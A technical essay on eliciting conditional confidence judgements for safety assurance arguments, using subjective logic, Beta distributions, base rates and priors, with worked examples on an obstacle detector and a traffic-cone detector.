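# Eliciting Conditional Confidence for Assurance Arguments: Counts, Base Rates, Conservative Priors and Verbal Scales

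## Assurance arguments and the confidence judgements they need

An assurance argument is a structured, reviewable argument that a system has a stated property, most often that it is safe or secure. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and supports these with evidence such as test results or design analyses. It also records assumptions beside the steps that depend on them. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), describes such an argument as "a reasoned, auditable artifact" that supports a top-level claim. The argument and its evidence together make up an assurance case. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares this with a court case, in which attorneys explain why evidence such as witnesses and fingerprints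 should persuade a jury.

Engineers and regulators often want to know how confident to be in a safety claim, not just whether to accept it, because the evidence is never complete and they have to decide whether more is worth paying for. To calculate a figure for that confidence, someone must judge, for each step of the argument, how likely the conclusion is if the premise holds and how likely it is if the premise fails. Elicitation is the process of obtaining these judgements from records or from people.

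### What the diagram records

Most authors of assurance arguments draw them. The most widely adopted notation, according to Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. A small GSN diagram, put into words, looks like this:

```
Goal G1: The system is safe
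  Strategy S1: Argue by eliminating every hazard
    Assumption A1 (attached to S1): The hazard list is complete
    Goal G2: The design eliminates hazard A
      Evidence Sn1: Fault tree for hazard A
    Goal G3: The design eliminates hazard B
      Evidence Sn2: Test results for hazard B
```

A goal is a claim that is either true or false. A strategy explains how lower goals support the one above them. An evidence item, which GSN calls a solution, only refers to a document and contains no claim of its own. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated, and it applies to everything below the element it is attached to. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads link a goal or strategy to its context.

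In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the arrows from G1 to G2 and G3 mean that if G2 and G3 are true, that is sufficient to establish G1. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so the arrows don't show how strong the support is. A fault tree that an experienced team has checked for a year and one that a trainee has quickly sketched produce the same circle and the same arrow. The standard leaves it "up to the reader to determine their belief" that the top goal has adequate support, and it adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

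A reader can doubt either the boxes or the arrows in such a diagram. G2 may be false because the fault tree contains a mistake. Even if G2 and G3 are both true, G1 may be false because there is a hazard C that nobody listed. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but further information can still overturn it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced the early development of GSN, used the term "warrant" for the unstated rule that justifies inferring the conclusion from the premise.

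Several people have tried to record the strength of the warrant without probabilities. Hawkins and colleagues proposed marking an arrow and attaching a separate confidence argument to it, in words, and GSN now has an extension for this. Goodenough and colleagues count reasons for doubt instead. In their example of a small program with four blocks of code, they identify eight reasons to doubt a claim about its testing and eliminate four, for a score of 4/8. But the score depends on how the author divides up the argument. If we count only the doubts that would directly contradict the claim, the same test scores 3/4 when the author argues block by block and 1/2 when the author argues path by path. Goodenough and colleagues accept that scores from different arguments therefore cannot be compared, and they never meant the score to be the probability that the system is safe.

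In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) express confidence numerically. They criticise GSN for having no rules for deriving confidence from the diagram. They propose attaching a measure of confidence to every goal, evidence item and assumption, and a pair of such measures to every arrow, so that a reviewer can inspect and dispute the warrant.

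### Opinions

The measure they use comes from subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Its basic object is the opinion. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, defines an opinion about a true-or-false proposition as four numbers between 0 and 1, written (b, d, u, a):

- b, belief, is the mass in support of the proposition being true;
- d, disbelief, is the mass in support of its being false;
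- u, uncertainty, is the mass committed to neither;
- a, the base rate, is the probability of the proposition before anyone counts specific evidence about it.

The first three always add up to 1, and the assessor leaves part of that total, u, uncommitted where evidence is lacking. The base rate, a, is not part of the sum. It determines what share of u is added to b when someone needs a single figure, the projected probability b + a × u.

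*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005), a paper for intelligence analysts, uses the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, a = 0.5) as its example. Its projected probability is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8.

An opinion with some uncertainty in it also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each possible value of the unknown probability is. Two parameters fix the curve, and its mean is α/(α + β):

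α = W × b/u + W × a

β = W × d/u + W × (1 − a)

Here W is the prior weight, the number of imaginary observations that the prior counts for, usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. In the example W × b/u is 2 × 0.7/0.2 = 7 and W × d/u is 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1. The opinion is therefore worth seven positive observations and one negative. The prior adds one imaginary observation on each side, which gives Beta(8, 2), with mean 8/10 = 0.8, the same as the projected probability. (The same relation, run backwards, turns counts into opinions.)

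Pope and Jøsang call 0.8 the "most likely value" of the future success rate, but it is actually the average. The curve peaks slightly higher, at 7/8, or 0.875. Reporting only 0.8 would also hide how wide the curve is after only eight observations. There is roughly one chance in five that the true rate lies below 0.7.

The case for using four numbers instead of one is clearest at the middle of the scale. The opinions (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), each with a base rate of 0.5, both project to 0.5. The first is a vacuous opinion, which represents no evidence either way, and its curve is the flat Beta(1, 1). The second represents evidence that is evenly split and so plentiful that no uncertainty remains. Jøsang contrasts the chance of heads on a fair coin, where 0.5 is solid knowledge, with the chance of life on a planet in a particular solar system, where 0.5 would reflect almost no knowledge.

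The two opinions also respond differently to new information. After one failure, the vacuous opinion becomes Beta(1, 2) and its projected probability drops from 0.5 to a third. The other stays at 0.5, and would stay there after a thousand failures. If instead the base rate is corrected to 0.1, the vacuous opinion's projected probability becomes 0.1 and the other's is still 0.5. The difference matters to an engineer because a component that fails in half of a very large number of trials needs redesign, while an untried component needs trials.

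Jøsang calls an opinion with u = 0 dogmatic, and he means this as a criticism. Such an opinion corresponds to an infinite amount of evidence, which nobody has, and he thinks it "arrogant and extreme" to state one when the format has a place for uncertainty. He does not make this criticism of ordinary probabilities, because their format has no place for it.

### The positive and the negative conditional

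For an arrow between a premise P and a conclusion C, calculating how far to believe C requires two opinions about C as well as the opinion about P. The positive conditional is the opinion about C supposing P is true, and the negative conditional is the opinion about C supposing P is false. Deduction combines the three opinions, in effect weighting each conditional by how likely its supposition is.

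The respondent judges how likely C is if P is true, and how likely C is if P is false. Neither judgement is about whether P is in fact true. Pope and Jøsang add that the respondent should make each judgement without considering any other evidence, partly because people cannot weigh many factors at once and partly because a reviewer could not otherwise follow the reasoning.

Pope and Jøsang regard it as a mistake to skip the second question, even when the premise looks well established. An analyst who knows that some item of evidence is true may see no point in asking what would follow if it were false, but the resulting model breaks down as soon as the evidence changes or comes into doubt. Nor can the second answer be worked out from the first. Someone who puts C at 95 percent if P is true might put it at 5 percent if P is false, but might also put it at zero, or at 90 percent, in which case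 P hardly matters.

The wording of the questions needs care too, as an example from Pope and Jøsang shows. A doctor wants to know how likely it is that a patient has an infectious disease. Contact with a carrier leads to infection 95 percent of the time, and the chance that this patient had contact is 10 percent. Pope and Jøsang use 0.1 for the negative conditional, the probability of infection given no contact, and arrive at about 19 percent, since 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185. But they describe that 0.1 as the share of infected people who had no contact with a carrier, which is the probability of no contact given infection. If one person in ten in the general population has contact, their description implies a negative conditional of about 0.012 and an overall chance of infection near 10.6 percent, so reversing the conditional nearly doubled the answer. Their paper is partly about avoiding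 such errors, and safety engineers filling in a questionnaire can presumably make them too.

### Other methods, much the same questions

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express confidence as an ordinary subjective probability. For each step from evidence to a claim, they ask assessors for one conditional probability, P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, rather than a pair of opinions. One is enough because they normally treat the evidence statement itself as certain. For example, it is on record that a set of tests reached a specified level of code coverage, so the assessor judges only whether this coverage shows that the software contains no unreachable code. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the same single conditional probability in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

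The other half of the question still plays a part. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply P(C | E) by their confidence in a side condition, such as that the testers measured coverage on the executable code rather than the source code. This product leaves out the possibility that the claim is true even though the side condition fails, which is equivalent to setting the negative conditional to zero. Before accepting a piece of evidence, they also compare its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

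Another school works with belief functions, which come from Dempster–Shafer theory and let an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted, much as u does in an opinion. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, built their Visual Assessment of Arguments method on that theory. They see the purpose of an argument structure as making expert judgement explicit and directing it to questions on which people can trust it. In a later belief-function method, by Idmessaoud and colleagues, assessors separately judge the effect of each supporting claim on its parent if the supporting claim is true and if it is false. Hobbs and Lloyd, who use Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), ask how far belief in a parent claim falls when only one supporting claim is false and how much doubt remains when all of them are true. All these schools need someone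 to judge how far C depends on P, though they describe that judgement in different terms.

Diemert and Weber estimated how many decisions a user would have to make for an argument of about 350 nodes, which is close to the average of six published cases. If the user has to set every parameter, the Bayesian-network method takes 971 decisions and the belief-function method takes 1,716. With software that fills in sensible defaults for four steps in five, the numbers fall to 480 and 735, or about 14 and 26 hours of work. The hours are less reliable than the counts, because Diemert and Weber did not time anyone. They assumed half a minute for each decision about a step and five minutes for each judgement about evidence. Half a minute seems short for deciding, for example, what to believe about a braking system if its hazard analysis turns out to be wrong. Their model argument contains 226 claims,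 so one pair of conditional judgements for each claim would make 452 judgements.

### A worked case and a procedure

Consider a hypothetical component that detects obstacles in front of a vehicle and must not miss more than a stated share of them. One step in its assurance argument has this premise and this conclusion:

P: the test suite covers the operating conditions.

C: the component stays within its missed-detection limit in use.

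Suppose that reviewers have examined the test suite and hold the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, a = 0.5) about P. It projects to 0.85 and corresponds to Beta(17, 3), the equivalent of sixteen observations in favour and two against. These are weights of evidence, not a literal tally. If P means that the suite covers every operating condition, a single condition shown to be missing would refute it. Somebody therefore has to say what "covers" requires before anyone can have an opinion about P.

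For the positive conditional, the reviewers suppose that coverage is adequate and ask how likely the component is to stay within its limit. This seems very likely if the component passed the tests, although the tests may have been too few or the cameras may age. The negative conditional, which supposes that coverage is inadequate, is harder to judge. If the suite leaves out heavy snow, for example, the component may still detect obstacles in snow well. A gap in the tests removes a reason to believe that missed detections are few, but it does not cause them. It is not obvious whether this should count as disbelief in C or as uncertainty about C.

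Herd and colleagues give a short procedure for assigning opinions to both conditionals. Where data exist, the assessor counts the cases for and against the conditional claim, sets a base rate and converts the result into an opinion. Where data for the negative conditional are sparse, the assessor adopts a conservative prior with high disbelief and documents it. Where there are no counts, experts choose from calibrated verbal categories that combine likelihood with confidence, and a published mapping converts each category into values for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate.

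Herd and colleagues describe the procedure in a few sentences and do not use it in their worked example. There they stipulate the same pair for every supporting arrow, (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. With perfect evidence, meaning b = 1 at every evidence item, the top-level goal comes out at (0.86, 0, 0.14), and they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the conditionals. The stipulated negative conditional is also dogmatic in Jøsang's sense. Applied to the obstacle detector, it would express complete certainty that the component exceeds its limit whenever its test suite has a gap.

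Herd and colleagues say that elicitation is not the focus of their paper and list it among the open challenges, noting that the number of conditionals grows with the argument. Cases of C without P are scarce because few firms knowingly field a component whose tests they believe to be inadequate, so it is unclear what an assessor following the procedure would count. The procedure also does not specify how high "high disbelief" should be. For the verbal categories, Herd and colleagues refer the reader to Pope and Jøsang, who offer a grid of nine grades of likelihood and five of certainty only as an example and leave the number of grades and the exact ranges to whoever applies it.

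## How two conditional opinions carry confidence from premise to conclusion

With single probabilities in place of opinions, the calculation is the law of total probability. The conclusion C can be true together with the premise P or without it, and the two cases add up:

p(C) = p(P) × p(C|P) + p(not-P) × p(C|not-P)

The reviewers of the obstacle detector put the probability that their test suite is adequate at 0.85. Suppose they also think that, if the suite is adequate, the component stays within its limit with probability 0.95. If they put the probability of staying within the limit given an inadequate suite at 0.05, then p(C), the overall probability that the component stays within its limit, is 0.815. If they put it at 0.90, p(C) is about 0.94.

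The gap between the two conditionals determines how much the premise matters, because a change in p(P) changes p(C) by that change times the gap. Jøsang (2008), in *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, calls the size of the gap the relevance of the premise to the conclusion. With conditionals of 0.95 and 0.90, the relevance is only 0.05, so raising confidence in the test suite by ten percentage points would raise confidence in the component by half a percentage point.

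### Mixing three opinions

An opinion about P also has an uncertain part, for which total probability has no term. Ivanovska and Jøsang, in *Predictive Reasoning in Subjective Bayesian Networks*, give a compact version of the deduction operator that deals with it. The opinion about C comes out as a weighted average of three opinions:

opinion about C = b × (positive conditional) + d × (negative conditional) + u × (opinion about C when P is vacuous)

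Here b, d and u are the belief, disbelief and uncertainty in the opinion about P. The averaging applies to each of the three separately. If P is certainly true, the result is the positive conditional unchanged, and if P is certainly false, it is the negative conditional.

Assessors supply the two conditionals, but the third opinion must be calculated. For a positive conditional of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a negative conditional of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and a base rate of 0.5 for P, the formula derived below gives a base rate of 0.588 for C.

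The first step is to calculate the projected probability of C. With no evidence about P, its probability is its base rate of 0.5, and total probability gives 0.5 × 0.859 + 0.5 × 0.318 = 0.588 for C. Many opinions have that projected probability, including the dogmatic opinion (0.588, 0.412, 0). The operator returns the one with the most uncertainty because there is no evidence about P.

Uncertainty can rise only so far, because Ivanovska and Jøsang require the belief in C to be at least the smaller of the two conditional beliefs, a principle they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Belief in C would be at least 0.2 whether P was true or false, so not knowing about P is no reason to go lower. Likewise, disbelief must be at least 0.1. Raising the uncertainty while holding the projected probability at 0.588 lowers belief and disbelief in the ratio 0.588 to 0.412. Belief reaches its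 minimum first, when uncertainty is 0.66, so the third opinion is (0.2, 0.14, 0.66).

With the reviewers' opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) about the test suite, the mixture is:

b = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68

d = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.154

u = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.166

This opinion projects to 0.778. The law of total probability, applied to the projected probabilities of the premise and the conditionals, always gives the same figure as deduction with opinions. Deduction only adds information about how much of that figure rests on evidence.

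Different tools may give different third opinions, though. Jøsang's 2013 draft defines the operator through nine cases. In one, where one conditional has both more belief and more disbelief than the other, the operator averages the conditionals without the maximising step. For conditionals of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), with base rates of 0.5, the third opinion has an uncertainty of 0.45 under the draft's definition and 0.75 under the compact one. Anyone comparing results from two tools would need to know which definition each uses.

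### The base rate of the conclusion

C needs a base rate too, and its conditionals already imply one. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, obtains it by applying total probability to base rates:

a_C = a_P × p(C|P) + (1 − a_P) × p(C|not-P)

Write the positive conditional as (b1, d1, u1) and the negative as (b2, d2, u2). Their projected probabilities are b1 + a_C × u1 and b2 + a_C × u2, so a_C appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives:

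a_C = [a_P × b1 + (1 − a_P) × b2] / [1 − a_P × u1 − (1 − a_P) × u2]

In the example this is (0.4 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.1) = 0.5/0.85 = 0.588. A base rate found this way is consistent with the conditionals, in the sense that someone who knows nothing about P gets a projected probability for C equal to C's base rate. Ivanovska and Jøsang also allow an assessor to take the base rate from another source, such as statistics. The assessor then has two prior figures for the same claim, which may differ.

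The derivation assumes that both conditionals use the same base rate. Jøsang states this as a condition in the 2008 article, and Ivanovska and Jøsang explain in a footnote that the floor on belief depends on it. If the base rates differ, the derived belief can be negative, which is impossible. Suppose the base rate of C is 0.5, but the assessor gives the negative conditional as vacuous with a base rate of 0.1. If P is certainly false, C must project to 0.1 with an uncertainty of 1. Its belief would then be 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4.

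So the operator needs both conditionals to share a base rate, although probability theory doesn't require this. C might well have different prior probabilities depending on whether P holds. In *Subjective Networks*, Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues let assessors set the base rates of conditionals freely when they describe a network, and Ivanovska and Jøsang mention relaxing the rule as a possibility. The 2013 draft is confusing because it gives each conditional its own base rate but uses neither in the formulas. Since the operator needs a shared base rate, an assessor who thinks C unlikely when P is false should express this as disbelief in the negative conditional.

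The consistent base rate can also mislead. If both conditionals are vacuous, the formula reduces to zero divided by zero, and the base rate has to come from elsewhere. A less obvious problem arises when the positive conditional is (0.95, 0, 0.05) and the assessors, having no idea what would follow if P were false, enter (0, 0, 1) as the negative conditional. With a base rate of 0.5 for P, the formula gives a_C = 0.475/0.475 = 1, so a vacuous premise would produce a conclusion that projects to certainty. This happens because a vacuous negative conditional projects to whatever a_C is, so the positive conditional alone determines a_C, and this one contains no disbelief.

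Imposing a base rate of 0.5 on C avoids that result but leads to another odd one. The third opinion becomes (0.475, 0, 0.525), which is a good deal of belief in C when nobody knows anything about the premise. Neither result seems acceptable in a safety argument, and a tool that computes base rates automatically could produce the first without warning.

### A published example reworked

Herd and colleagues use the conditional opinions (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0, 1, 0) throughout their example, the second because they treat each premise as necessary for its conclusion. With a base rate of 0.5 for the premise P, the consistent base rate of the conclusion C is 0.475/0.975, or about 0.487. The smaller conditional belief and the smaller conditional disbelief are both zero, so nothing limits the uncertainty and the third opinion is fully vacuous. In the resulting mixture, belief in C is 0.95 times the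 belief in P, disbelief in C equals disbelief in P, and the rest is uncertainty.

Three goals in their example each rest directly on one evidence item. For the opinions they consider, the arithmetic gives:

| Opinion about the evidence | Calculated opinion about the goal | As printed by Herd and colleagues | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.00, 0.05) | 0.974 |
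| (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.855, 0, 0.145) | (0.86, 0.00, 0.14) | 0.926 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) | 0.828 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | 0.633 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.487 |

The figures agree, apart from rounding. Herd and colleagues do not give the base rates of their goals, though they mention 0.5 as a common choice. With 0.5, the last row would be (0, 0.025, 0.975) and the other rows would be the same to two decimal places, so their figures fit the consistent base rate better. For one goal higher up, the printed belief with perfect evidence is 0.91, but it should be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, because the only other source feeding into that goal is vacuous.

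In the last row, nobody knows anything about the evidence or, therefore, the goal, yet the projected probability is 0.487. Anyone shown only that number would mistake ignorance for roughly even odds. If the premise had a base rate of 0.9, the same vacuous conclusion would project to about 0.90, and a manager might well approve a system based on that figure.

In an example from Jøsang's 2008 article, intelligence analysts observe a neighbouring country's troop movements and try to infer its plans. The three possible conclusions are no aggression, a minor operation and an invasion. No aggression has the highest projected probability, 0.54, but the belief in it is zero. The whole 0.54 is its base rate of 0.70 multiplied by an uncertainty of 0.77. The limited firm evidence supports a minor operation (belief 0.16) or an invasion (0.07).

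Ignorance about a premise and disbelief in it are easy to confuse, but they have very different effects on the conclusion. Herd and colleagues apply the same operator to assumptions, with the assumption as the premise and the goal it is attached to as the conclusion. In their mixed-evidence scenario, the top-level goal has the opinion (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) if its assumption holds. If the goal is certainly false when the assumption fails, a vacuous opinion about the assumption gives the goal (0.035, 0.05, 0.915), which projects to 0.41. Full disbelief in the assumption gives (0, 1, 0), which projects to zero. When Herd and colleagues vary the assumption to test its influence, they label one case "Full Uncertainty" but give it the values (0, 1, 0), which mean total disbelief.

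Part of the uncertainty in a deduced opinion comes from the rule that maximises it. Ivanovska and colleagues describe another approach that treats the premise and the conditionals as independent Beta distributions, calculates the mean and variance of the resulting probability of C, and fits a new Beta distribution to them. For the premise (0.9, 0, 0.1) in the table, this gives roughly (0.89, 0.03, 0.08) instead of (0.855, 0, 0.145). Both opinions project to 0.926, but the fitted one is equivalent to about 22 observations and the deduced one to about 12, so the deduction operator discards nearly half of the evidence in this example. This is cautious, but it means the u of a deduced conclusion should not be read as an exact measure of how much is known.

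### Multiplying by a single conditional

Bloomfield and Rushby extend their rule for evidence, which needs no negative conditional, to steps between claims. For a step with one subclaim, they calculate confidence in the parent claim by multiplying confidence in the subclaim, confidence in the side condition and a factor for the strength of the inference. In their example, these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which gives 0.684.

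The same multiplication produces the belief column in the table above, where 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An opinion divides the remainder between disbelief and uncertainty, while Bloomfield and Rushby call all of it doubt.

They define confidence in a claim as the total probability of all the scenarios in which the claim is true. Some of those are scenarios in which the subclaim or the side condition fails and the parent claim is true anyway, and the product omits them. Treating the subclaim and side condition as independent, as they do, both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Total probability then gives:

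p(parent) = 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × p(parent | at least one fails)

The first term is their 0.684. The second is between 0 and 0.28, so the probability of the parent claim is between 0.684 and 0.964. If the omitted conditional were 0.5, the probability would be 0.824. The product is therefore a lower bound, and it equals the probability only if the parent claim is certainly false whenever one of its supports fails. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their earlier product rule with a "greater than or equal to" sign, but they write the new rule for a single subclaim with an equals sign, although it omits the same kind of term.

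The paper's example of unreachable code shows why it matters whether people read the number as a probability or as a lower bound. If the testers measured coverage on the source code instead of the executable code, confidence in the side condition is 0, and the rule gives 0 confidence that the software contains no unreachable code. A probability of 0 would mean that such code is certainly present, which nobody has shown. The number is correct as a lower bound but uninformative, because the evidence establishes nothing either way.

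Bloomfield and Rushby don't ask the second question because their method, Assurance 2.0, requires reviewers to first satisfy themselves that every claim in the argument is true and that the reasoning is sound. Reviewers use numbers only afterwards, to measure the remaining doubt. An argument with a false premise has already failed that review, so there is little interest in what would follow if the premise were false. This seems reasonable for deciding whether to accept an argument. It is less helpful for deciding where to spend money on more evidence, because doubt about a subclaim lowers the product by the same amount whether the subclaim's failure would hardly affect the parent claim or would defeat it.

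The product is a lower bound only if the inference factor of 0.95 is not too high and the subclaim and the side condition do not tend to fail in different scenarios. If they never fail together, both hold with a probability of only 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, and the bound falls to 0.665. Negation turns a lower bound into an upper bound, which matters because Assurance 2.0 has a type of step that concludes that a claim is false, for instance that a suspected flaw is absent. If 0.3 is a lower bound on the probability of the flaw, then 0.7 is an upper bound on the probability that there is no flaw, and should not be treated as a cautious estimate.

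## Turning counts of successes and failures into a conditional opinion

Deduction needs two conditional opinions for every arrow. Where an organisation has kept records of similar cases, an assessor can calculate these opinions from counts. Let r be the number of past cases in which the claim proved true, s the number in which it proved false, and W the prior weight. Call their total T, so that T = r + s + W. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty are the shares of that total:

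b = r/T, d = s/T, u = W/T

This reverses the earlier conversion from opinions to Beta distributions, and the corresponding distribution is Beta(r + W × a, s + W × (1 − a)). The opinion is vacuous when there are no cases, and every new case lowers u, whether it is a success or a failure.

### What to count

For the positive conditional, the assessor takes past cases in which the premise P held and splits them by whether the conclusion C proved true. For the negative conditional, the assessor does the same with cases in which P failed.

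In the obstacle-detector example, the conclusion (that the component stays within its missed-detection limit) is about a whole component, so one case is a component with a service record, however many obstacles it has met. Suppose the manufacturer can trace 51 comparable components. Of the 48 with adequate test suites, 45 stayed within their limits and 3 did not. Of the 3 with inadequate suites, 1 stayed within its limit and 2 did not. With W = 2:

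positive conditional: (45/50, 3/50, 2/50) = (0.90, 0.06, 0.04)

negative conditional: (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4)

Whoever sorts the cases should decide whether P held from documents that existed at release. When a component does badly in service, investigators re-examine its tests and may well find a gap, but nobody looks as hard at the tests of a component that did well. If hindsight moved two of the three bad cases from the first group to the second, the opinions would become (0.94, 0.02, 0.04) and (0.14, 0.57, 0.29). With a base rate of 0.5, the gap between their projected probabilities would grow from 0.52 to 0.67, making the premise seem more relevant than it does from the original records.

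The negative conditional rests on only three cases because manufacturers seldom release a component when P is false. When a review finds a gap in a test suite, engineers normally extend the suite or hold the component back, so nobody obtains a service record with P false. At three cases in every 51 releases, the manufacturer would need about 816 releases to reduce the uncertainty of the negative conditional to 0.04.

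The few components that go into service despite inadequate testing are unlikely to be typical. A manager may have released one because the other evidence for it was unusually strong, in which case the count makes inadequate testing look less harmful than it usually is. Or the deadline that cut short the testing may also have cut short the design work, in which case the count makes inadequate testing look more harmful than it usually is. One good case and two bad ones are too few to show which of these happened.

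Development records might supply a few more cases. If engineers found a gap in the test suite, ran the missing tests and then fixed the component, the first run of those tests shows how the unfixed version performed under the conditions the suite had omitted. This is only a test result, but it comes from the components that the manufacturer withheld. Without such records, the assessor has to rely largely on a prior.

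### Choosing the prior weight

With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is (r + W/2)/(r + s + W). Setting W = 2 gives (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession and follows from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally plausible. Setting W = 1 gives (r + 0.5)/(r + s + 1), which follows from the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is higher near 0 and 1. Setting W = 0 gives the observed frequency, so one success in one trial would give a probability of 1.

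*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) sets out the statistician Peter Walley's method for avoiding the choice of a single prior. The analyst fixes only the prior's total weight, W, and considers every way of dividing it between the outcomes, which gives a range of probabilities. The lower probability that the next case is good is r/(r + s + W), and the upper probability is (r + W)/(r + s + W). These are b and b + u, so an opinion built from counts gives a range without a base rate. A new component has a probability between 0.90 and 0.94 of staying within its limit if its suite is adequate, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if its suite is inadequate. The base rate, which the assessor must get from somewhere else, selects a point in the range.

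One reason to prefer a range is that the flat prior depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes, as *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out. Bernard's lectures use Walley's example of a bag of marbles, from which someone draws three blue, two green and one red. Under a flat prior, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8 if the analyst groups the colours as red and not red, and 2/9 if the analyst lists all three. Walley's range with a weight of 2 is 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases.

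Walley recommended a weight of 1 or 2. Jøsang normally uses 2 and advises against anything larger, because the curve would then respond too little to new observations. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, reject a weight of 2 for their example from reliability analysis. The system has four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The analyst's prior expectation that a failure event involves exactly three components is 0.015. The record cuts this to 0.0008 with a weight of 2, and to 0.0033 with a weight of 10. Troffaes and colleagues call 2 an "excessively poor choice" here, since multiple failures are rare and 36 events without a triple failure are weak evidence against one.

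They also suggest eliciting the weight by asking how many good cases in a row it would take to halve your prior probability of a bad one. The answer is W, so using W = 2 means that two good cases would be enough. An assessor can adapt the question to a true-or-false claim.

The disagreement is partly about starting points. Jøsang has in mind an assessor with no prior information, who has little to lose by learning fast. Troffaes and colleagues start from an informed estimate of a rare event, and a short clean record should not wipe it out. For the obstacle detector the choice matters much more to one conditional than to the other:

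| W | Positive conditional (45 good, 3 bad) | Negative conditional (1 good, 2 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) |
| 10 | (0.78, 0.05, 0.17) | (0.08, 0.15, 0.77) |

A larger W leaves more uncertainty, but whether it gives a more cautious result depends on the base rate. If the assessor has set the base rate of C at 0.95, the negative conditional projects to 0.58 with W = 2 and to 0.81 with W = 10. With the heavier prior, the two bad cases do less to lower the optimistic assumption.

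### A rate and a claim about a rate

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the mapping to a camera system that looks for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66 percent. With W = 2, these counts give the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008), which they attach to a claim about the detector's performance.

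These counts directly support the proposition that the detector will find the next cone. A safety requirement usually has a different form, such as "recall is at least 0.95", which is a claim about a rate and is either true or false of the detector as a whole. The 2,440 cones are evidence about that claim, but none of them is an instance of it. If the assessor entered (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) as the opinion about the requirement, the opinion would be the same whether the required recall was 0.90 or 0.99.

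The Beta distribution gives the right figure. With a base rate of 0.5, the counts correspond to Beta(2335, 107), and confidence that recall is at least t is the share of the area under the curve that lies above t:

confidence = ∫ₜ¹ p²³³⁴(1 − p)¹⁰⁶ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ p²³³⁴(1 − p)¹⁰⁶ dp

A spreadsheet computes this as 1 − BETA.DIST(t, 2335, 107, TRUE). The results are:

| Required recall | Confidence that the detector meets it |
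|---|---|
| 0.94 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.97 | less than 0.001 |

The result can be roughly checked by hand using the curve's mean, 2335/2442 = 0.9562, and its standard deviation, about 0.0041. A recall of 0.95 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and 0.96 is 0.9 above it. The prior hardly matters with so many observations. If the assessor moved all the prior weight to one side or the other, the 0.93 would change only to 0.91 or 0.94.

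So the same test supports a requirement of 0.95 fairly well and counts against a requirement of 0.96, although the two differ by one cone in a hundred. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how machine learning metrics relate to safety requirements and how confidently anyone can reason from them. *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* (Lee, 2015) also proposes a Bayesian treatment of fixed requirements and uncertain evidence.

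The 0.93 is a single probability that already reflects the limited sample size, and the mapping from counts does not show how to divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Writing it as (0.93, 0.07, 0) would produce a dogmatic opinion, which no later test could change. To get an opinion about a threshold claim directly from counts, an assessor needs a population of detectors and a record of how many met the threshold. The 48 components in the running example are one such population. Each may have encountered thousands of obstacles, but each adds only one to r or s.

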